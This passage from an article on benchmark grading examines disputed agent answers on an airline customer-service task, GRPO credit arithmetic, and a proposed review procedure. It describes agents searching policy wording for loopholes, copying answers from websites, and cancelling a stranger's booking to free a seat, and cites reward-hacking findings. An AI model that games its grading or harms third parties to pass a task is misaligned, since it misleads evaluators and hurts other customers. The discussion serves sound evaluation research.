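| Changed the wrong customer's flight | Not met | Broken |

A single pass rate based on the original key would credit the refusal and fail the other three. Grading only on the customer's request would credit both the upgrade and the direct change. Recording two marks lets a company that cares most about its rules and one that cares most about its customers use the same results.

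Marking the outcome and rule-following separately also deals with most answers an agent has looked up. The outcome is correct, but the agent broke a rule if the task said not to search for the solution. This works only if someone has written the rule. An agent that frees a seat by cancelling a stranger's booking would get two good marks if the policy never mentioned other passengers. No set of rules covers everything an agent might do, so separate marks reduce the number of disputed cases, but graders still need a way to decide the rest.

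### Why credit in training is different

In training, a generous ruling changes the model as well as its score. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the flight task, refusing the change six times and upgrading the cabin first twice. The GRPO formula gives these values under three possible rulings:

| Ruling | Value of each refusal | Value of each upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Only refusals earn credit | +0.58 | −1.73 |
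| Only upgrades earn credit | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Both earn credit | 0 | 0 |

If only upgrades earn credit, training reinforces each one three times as strongly as it discourages each refusal, because successes are rare in the group. This is useful if the upgrade is a good solution, but if it is a loophole, training will make it common. Training also reinforces the reasoning that led to the upgrade, in this case a search through the airline's policy for wording that allowed what another sentence forbade. The model may then apply that habit to rules that matter more than fare conditions. Nobody has shown that this loophole would generalise this way, but *School of Reward Hacks* found that models trained to exploit harmless tasks could behave badly elsewhere.

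The written policy allowed each step of the upgrade route, so penalising it would teach the model to refuse help that the rules permit, or to guess at unwritten intentions. Crediting both answers avoids teaching either lesson, but the model then learns nothing from the group, which has the same effect as leaving the task out.

It is better to rewrite the task so that the policy matches the answer key. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when told explicitly in the policy that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a change, including indirect ones. With that wording, refusing is clearly correct, and rewarding refusal teaches the model to follow instructions. If the airline is happy to sell upgrades, the developer can instead change the key to accept them.

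The two uses also differ in how easily a developer can reverse a mistake. Developers can recalculate a benchmark score from stored transcripts within hours. In training, a bad reward changes the model's parameters, and undoing that may mean returning to an earlier version and training again. Developers can therefore keep a disputed result in a benchmark if they note the dispute, but they should not train on a disputed task until someone has ruled on it.

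### A procedure for disputed results

The procedure below is a proposal made here, not an established standard, although researchers and benchmark maintainers already use parts of it.

1. **Read the transcript.** Reviewers should read passes as well as failures, ideally without knowing which model produced them. On a large benchmark, they can read a random sample of each. A final answer or a database record won't show whether the agent looked up the solution or cancelled someone else's booking.

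2. **Check the stated rules.** Kirgis and colleagues' reviewing instructions are a good starting point for failures. They blame the benchmark only if the agent followed the written policy, reasonably did what the user asked, and failed because the key was stricter than the policy, conflicted with the database or assumed one reading of an ambiguous request. The upgrade route meets these conditions, since the key demanded a refusal that the policy's wording didn't require. The cancel-and-rebook route meets them only if the policy allowed that customer to cancel. Kirgis and colleagues' instructions skip any attempt that passed, so reviewers need to check separately whether passes broke a rule.

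3. **Ask the rule's author.** The stated rules can't settle what an unwritten limit was meant to be, and the developer of the model has an interest in the answer. For the flight task, the question for Sierra would be whether a customer who pays for an upgrade may then change flights, and whether they may downgrade afterwards. Sierra did later revise the Airline tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits an audit by Amazon and proposals from Anthropic, among others, for changes that corrected expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading criteria. The announcement doesn't single out the upgrade route, but the process was sound in one respect, because outsiders proposed the corrections and the benchmark's owner adopted them.

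4. **Amend the key or the task.** If the author accepts the route, the key should accept it too. If the author rejects it, the task should state the limit, so that the next agent has a fair chance to respect it. When the author can't decide, the task isn't ready to be used for scoring.

5. **Re-grade every model.** Anthropic followed this principle on another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. After rewriting the judge's instructions to reduce false negatives, it also re-graded GPT-5's existing transcripts, and the competitor's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. Re-grading stored work is enough when only the grader has changed. If the instructions or tools have changed, the agents have to attempt the task again. The Terminal-Bench team adopted this distinction in the version numbers for its benchmark of command-line tasks, so that a change in the first number tells users to rerun their models.

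6. **Publish both scores.** Readers can then see how much of a change came from the rulings. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-Bench Airline warns that 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems, and Princeton gives the other 26 a page of their own. For version 2.1 of its benchmark, Terminal-Bench (2026) charted how the pass rates of several models changed on the 28 tasks that the team had amended.

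Suppose a model passes 40 of 50 tasks, a score of 80%. Reviewers read all 50 transcripts. They accept four of the ten failures as valid solutions and reject one pass because the model copied the answer from a website. The total becomes 40 + 4 − 1 = 43, or 86%. If the reviewers had read only the failures, the score would have been 88%.

The standard error of the original score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 points. It measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of similar tasks. The rulings therefore moved the score by about one standard error, and a 6-point gap between two models on so few tasks would be weak evidence that one was better. Running the same 50 tasks again won't average out the error from a faulty key.

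Now suppose model B originally passed 42 tasks, and reviewers accept three of its failures and strike out none of its passes:

| Model | Original key | Only A re-graded | Both re-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| B | 84% | 84% | 90% |

Re-grading A alone would put it ahead of B, even though B passed more tasks under both versions of the key.
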